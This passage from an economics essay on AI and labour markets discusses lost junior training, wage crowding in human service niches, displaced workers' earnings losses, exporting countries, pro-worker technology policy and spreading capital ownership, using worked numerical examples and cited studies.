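Checking, judgement and management all draw on tacit knowledge, which people gain largely by doing junior work alongside someone experienced. If machines take over the junior work, fewer people may become good enough to supervise the machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can do this kind of damage even if every junior still has a job. In Ide's model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill. Each expert takes on several novices, so the best experts' methods spread through the economy and make it grow.

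Suppose three lawyers have skill levels of 10, 6 and 4, and each practice needs three trainees. There are six trainees, and the two better lawyers hire them all.

1. The trainees become lawyers with an average skill of 8.
2. Software then takes over some of the trainees' tasks, so each practice needs only two of them.
3. The third lawyer hires the two trainees whom the others no longer need. More practices are now open, so output rises.
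4. The next generation's average skill is only 6.7, because fewer trainees learned from the best lawyer.

Trainees would pay to work for the best lawyer, since what they learned would raise their earnings for the rest of their careers. But they have no savings, and they cannot borrow against tacit knowledge because a lender cannot repossess it. They can pay only by working for low wages, and automation makes that work less valuable to the lawyer. In the model, the eventual loss of skill can outweigh the immediate gain in output from automation.

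Better software can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the lawyers enough time to run two teams of two trainees each, the best lawyer trains four of the six and average skill rises to 8.7. Technology that creates new tasks for juniors also speeds up learning. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of training places better than this kind of expansion, perhaps because current tools save experts too little time.

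That evidence is thin. Several studies find weaker employment among young people in exposed occupations, but none tracks whom these young people end up learning from. Ide cites only anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. These graduates would not be counted as unemployed, but they might still have lost the chance to learn from a better teacher.

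The model also assumes that novices learn only from the person they work for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that AI could provide simulated practice, which would help people discover their talents and master a job sooner. In the experiment in Argentina, less educated people did slightly better on their own after using an AI assistant, which gives this idea a little support. But a simulator can teach a surgeon or a negotiator only what its designers have managed to include, and tacit knowledge is the hardest to include.

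A shortage of new experts would benefit existing ones, who would face fewer competitors as demand for checking grew. It would hurt people who never got the chance to learn and customers who needed an expert later.

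## Whether human niches can hold a whole workforce

One accountant who retrains as a physiotherapist has almost no effect on what physiotherapists earn. If a hundred thousand accountants do it, pay falls unless demand for physiotherapy grows as fast as the number of physiotherapists. Advice to retrain can therefore work for one person but fail when everybody follows it.

The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which customers buy more of the work when its price falls by 1%. If ε is constant,

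new wage ÷ old wage = (demand multiple ÷ worker multiple)^(1/ε).

The demand multiple is how many times as much work customers would buy at any given wage. If the number of workers doubles and demand stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−1/ε). The table shows what happens in a niche that used to pay £40,000 a year.

| Elasticity of demand | Wage after the number of workers doubles | Wage if demand also grows by half | Wage if demand also doubles |
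|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £10,000 | £22,500 | £40,000 |
| 1 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| 2 | £28,300 | £34,600 | £40,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in demand, doubling the number of workers halves their total earnings. Haircuts are probably like this, because people wouldn't need them much more often if they were cheaper. House cleaning is probably closer to the last row, since many households would pay for it if it cost less.

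As with physical work, crowding is most likely to lower pay in the niches that are easiest to enter. A niche can employ many people at good pay only if demand grows quickly, which Imas expects to happen when customers get richer.

American taxi drivers faced this kind of crowding when ride-hailing apps let almost anyone with a car compete with them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, count 288,971 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,371 in 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. With an elasticity of 1 and no growth in demand, they would have fallen to about 25%. The paper's main text puts the rise in drivers at only about 60%, which does not match these counts, but even that rise would have meant a fall to 42% under the same assumptions. Demand must therefore have grown a lot or responded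 strongly to price, and the apps probably helped by making rides cheaper and easier to find. Because these are annual earnings, part-time driving may also explain some of the fall. The occupation took in many more people at somewhat lower relative pay, but driverless taxis may now replace them.

### The size of the candidate sectors

The niches people most often mention are small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, according to Forethought. The sector's wages are under 0.6% of GDP, so even if they grew tenfold, they would be less than 6% of today's GDP.

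Most people in the sector could also earn far less than its average pay. Suppose 1,000 musicians share £40 million a year, an average of £40,000 each. If recordings let the ten most popular take half of the money, the other 990 average about £20,200. The risk is greatest where one person can serve a huge audience. It is smaller in nursing, because even the most sought-after nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

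Care and teaching employ many more people. Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is about 30% of the 163.6 million people whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counted as employed in October 2026. But his figure covers whole sectors, so it presumably includes hospital accountants and others whose work customers never see.

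Health care is growing, but slowly compared with the number of people who might need work. It added an average of 31,000 jobs a month in the year before October, when the whole economy added 48,000. Employment in leisure and hospitality barely changed in October. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, and revisions removed 78,000 from the totals for the two previous months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

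Health care is adding 31,000 jobs a month, or about 370,000 a year. If AI displaced 5% of American workers, about 8.2 million people, health care would need 22 years to absorb them, even if they filled every new job. This assumes hiring continues at the same pace, but it could speed up if displaced workers accepted lower pay or patients wanted more care. To absorb them quickly without a fall in pay, demand would have to grow much faster than it does now.

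Much of the money would also have to come from governments. Public insurance programmes cover 43% of American health spending, and public budgets cover 92% of school spending, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Richer parents may want smaller classes, but schools will hire more teachers only if voters agree to pay for them. If income moves from wages to capital, governments that depend on taxing wages will have to raise the money in other ways.

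Some displaced workers will find jobs in occupations that don't exist yet. Few people used the term "data science" before 2008. By 2024 the field employed 246,000 Americans at a median salary of $113,000, but they made up less than 0.2% of all workers. Amazon created far more jobs, over 1.5 million between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehouses and delivery, where pay is low because almost anyone can learn the work.

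### What displaced workers earn afterwards

Moving to a new occupation is often expensive for the worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, abolished the job or ran short of work. By January 2026, 66% were working again, including 73% of those aged 25 to 54 and 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Among people who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. The figures cover every cause of displacement, so they don't measure the effect of AI.

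*Too fast to adjust* (2026) uses American survey data to estimate how much of their earlier pay displaced workers keep if they find another job. The last column of the table uses these estimates to calculate the total loss up to age 67, discounted at 4% a year and assuming the pay gap never closes.

| | Weekly pay in the lost job | Share of real pay kept | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | $1,062 | 95% | $55,000 |
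| Prime-age workers | $1,771 | 92% | $112,000 |
| Older workers | $1,878 | 74% | $149,000 |

Older workers lose the most in total, although they have the fewest years left to work. Some may have chosen shorter hours, which would exaggerate their estimated loss. But the estimates also leave out people who never found another job, and the pay rises that young workers would have received if they had kept their old jobs.

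Younger workers can adapt to automation even when the people who lose their jobs do not. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators, who were replaced by mechanical switches in the twentieth century. Years later, many of the women who had lost their jobs were out of work or in lower-paid occupations. But younger women found other kinds of work, and their arrival did not lower wages there much. This is encouraging evidence about crowding, but it concerns a single occupation. If AI replaced people in many occupations at once, the next generation would have fewer other jobs to turn to.

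*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models many occupations changing together. Workers in the model have five kinds of skill and choose jobs by weighing pay, working conditions and the chance to learn against the cost of switching. For example, if switching costs 30% of a year's pay and the new job pays 5% more, a worker needs six years to break even, so a 30-year-old may move while a 63-year-old stays.

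In the model, AI can make people faster, take over tasks, or simplify tasks so that less skilled people can do them. In the middle of three scenarios for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, as with the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study. But workers who move into these occupations can still gain if their old jobs paid less. Average pay in the model can therefore rise even as some occupations become crowded.

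However, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3% once Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of learning to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers. Their estimates of what AI can do also come from language models' ratings of tasks, although these broadly agree with expert assessments and experiments. In the model, verbal skill loses the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up better. Law and philosophy degrees become less valuable, and engineering degrees become more valuable.

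### Countries that export cognitive work

The problem is harder for poorer countries that sell mental work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, which export programming and call-centre services. If a London bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank or its customers keep the savings. They may spend some of the money on human services, but mostly on ones near home, such as London restaurants and carers. In Manila, the former call-centre workers look for local jobs just when local customers have less to spend.

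Crowding and falling demand then both reduce pay. If the number of people offering local services rises by 20% and demand for them falls by 10%, pay falls by 25% when the price elasticity of demand is 1, and by 44% when it is 0.5. Payments for AI also go abroad, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model of a country that imports AI.

Several things could reduce the harm to poorer countries. A cheaper currency would attract tourists and help other exporters. Nurses and carers could work in richer countries and send money home, if those countries let them in. AI tutoring and medical advice could be especially valuable where teachers and doctors are scarce. Imas gives no data on poorer countries, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

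### Steering technology

Governments could try to influence which machines companies build, so that workers do not have to keep finding work that machines can't do. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it lets people do more and makes their skills more valuable. They sort technologies into five categories.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
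|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen meter that lets a technician do a test that used to take several specialists | Up for newcomers, possibly down for the specialists | Up or down | Unclear |
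| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need new kinds of installation work | Up | Up | Yes |

The first two are unclear because higher output can lower prices. If electricians work twice as fast but the price of a job falls by more than half, they earn less per hour.

New tasks have historically done the most to offset automation. More than six in ten Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks do not always help the people machines displace. After 1980, automation mostly affected factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was for professionals, technicians and managers, and often required a degree.

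Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies build too few pro-worker tools, partly because automation weakens workers' bargaining power. For example, a firm might divide £100 equally between its workers and its owners. If a machine reduces the total to £95 but lets the firm pay workers only £35, the owners' income rises from £50 to £60. The owners will want the machine even though it makes the firm less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame AI developers' focus on building machines that outperform people at everything.

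They suggest nine kinds of policy. Governments could use health and education spending to encourage tools that help nurses and teachers, and could stop taxing labour more heavily than investment in equipment and software. Other proposals include research grants, stronger rights for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules.

The economist Joshua Gans sees a contradiction in Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker AI (Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*). Expertise pays well when it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it also tends to lower its price. Gans points out that, by that standard, universal education would not clearly be pro-worker either. This is a good objection to praising tools that level expertise, but Acemoglu and colleagues already count those tools as mixed. The objection does not apply to new tasks, which increase both the demand for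 expertise and the number of people who have it.

Gans also objects that most of the policies are not tied to any specific market failure. The objection is fair for some, such as building AI expertise in government, which would be useful for almost any policy. But the tax proposal does address a specific distortion, and so would any measure that made it less profitable to automate just to weaken workers' bargaining position.

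In practice, officials also can't foresee what a technology will do. EIG notes that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, still called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. To discourage harmful automation, officials would have to predict whether a tool would replace workers or assist them, how much it would raise productivity, and what later inventions it would make possible. Mechanical telephone switches harmed operators but led to the digital switches behind modern communications. The largest AI companies also know more than regulators and could influence the rules to keep out competitors. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that countless business decisions, more than any government plan, determine how technology affects jobs.

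Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI assistant that advises cleaners in the Pacific Northwest and checks their work to be potentially pro-worker. They think Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers probably uses similar technology, but to control people more closely. They can't say which use employers will prefer in the long run, so a subsidy for the technology could fund either.

Steering also becomes harder as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to assisting experts than to replacing them, because an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes while a replacement has to be almost flawless. The advantage of assisting shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, new tasks help workers only while people can learn them faster or do them more cheaply than machines. Electricians gained work from fibre optics partly because no machine could learn to install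 the cables.

Governments also have little research funding with which to steer AI. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. That is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single recent quarter, though Acemoglu and colleagues consider it enough to make a difference. The US government has much more influence through government purchases of health care and education, which run to trillions of dollars.

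### Spreading the ownership of capital

Workers lose less from automation if they own part of the capital that replaces them. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, capital is much more unequally distributed than pay, so the gap between rich and poor widens when a larger share of income goes to capital.

Suppose income per person is £50,000, with £30,000 from wages and £20,000 from capital. AI raises income per person to £80,000 but lowers wages to £20,000, so income from capital rises to £60,000. Someone who earns the average wage and owns no capital loses £10,000 a year. A sixth of the average capital holding would make up that loss by providing £10,000 a year. Someone with the average wage and an average holding would have their income rise from £50,000 to £80,000.

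A government could give every citizen shares, or hold shares through a public fund and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with a fund built on its oil revenue. Neither approach requires predicting which jobs will survive. More people could afford human services, so pay in the niches would depend less on the tastes of a few rich owners. The collapse in consumer spending in the Citrini scenario would also be less likely.

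But somebody has to pay for the shares. Investors who expect AI to be very profitable have already bid up share prices, so a government that borrows to buy shares can't count on a profit. To make people without capital reliably better off, the government has to take money from somebody else, and higher taxes on capital may discourage investment or drive it abroad. People who receive shares may also sell them when they need cash, which would concentrate ownership again. A public fund prevents this but gives politicians control over a large part of the economy.

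An equal dividend is also a poor way to help the first people whom AI displaces. On the figures above, an older displaced worker who finds another job earns about $25,000 a year less, and a $3,000 dividend would cover about an eighth of that loss. EIG favours policies that cushion displaced workers' losses and help them change jobs. These policies are better targeted while most people still earn a good living from work, but they would be less useful if there were few good jobs available.

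Shared ownership is hardest to arrange in countries that lose their service exports. Most of the profits from AI would be earned abroad, where their governments can't easily tax them, and buying shares in foreign AI companies would take money just as export income was falling.
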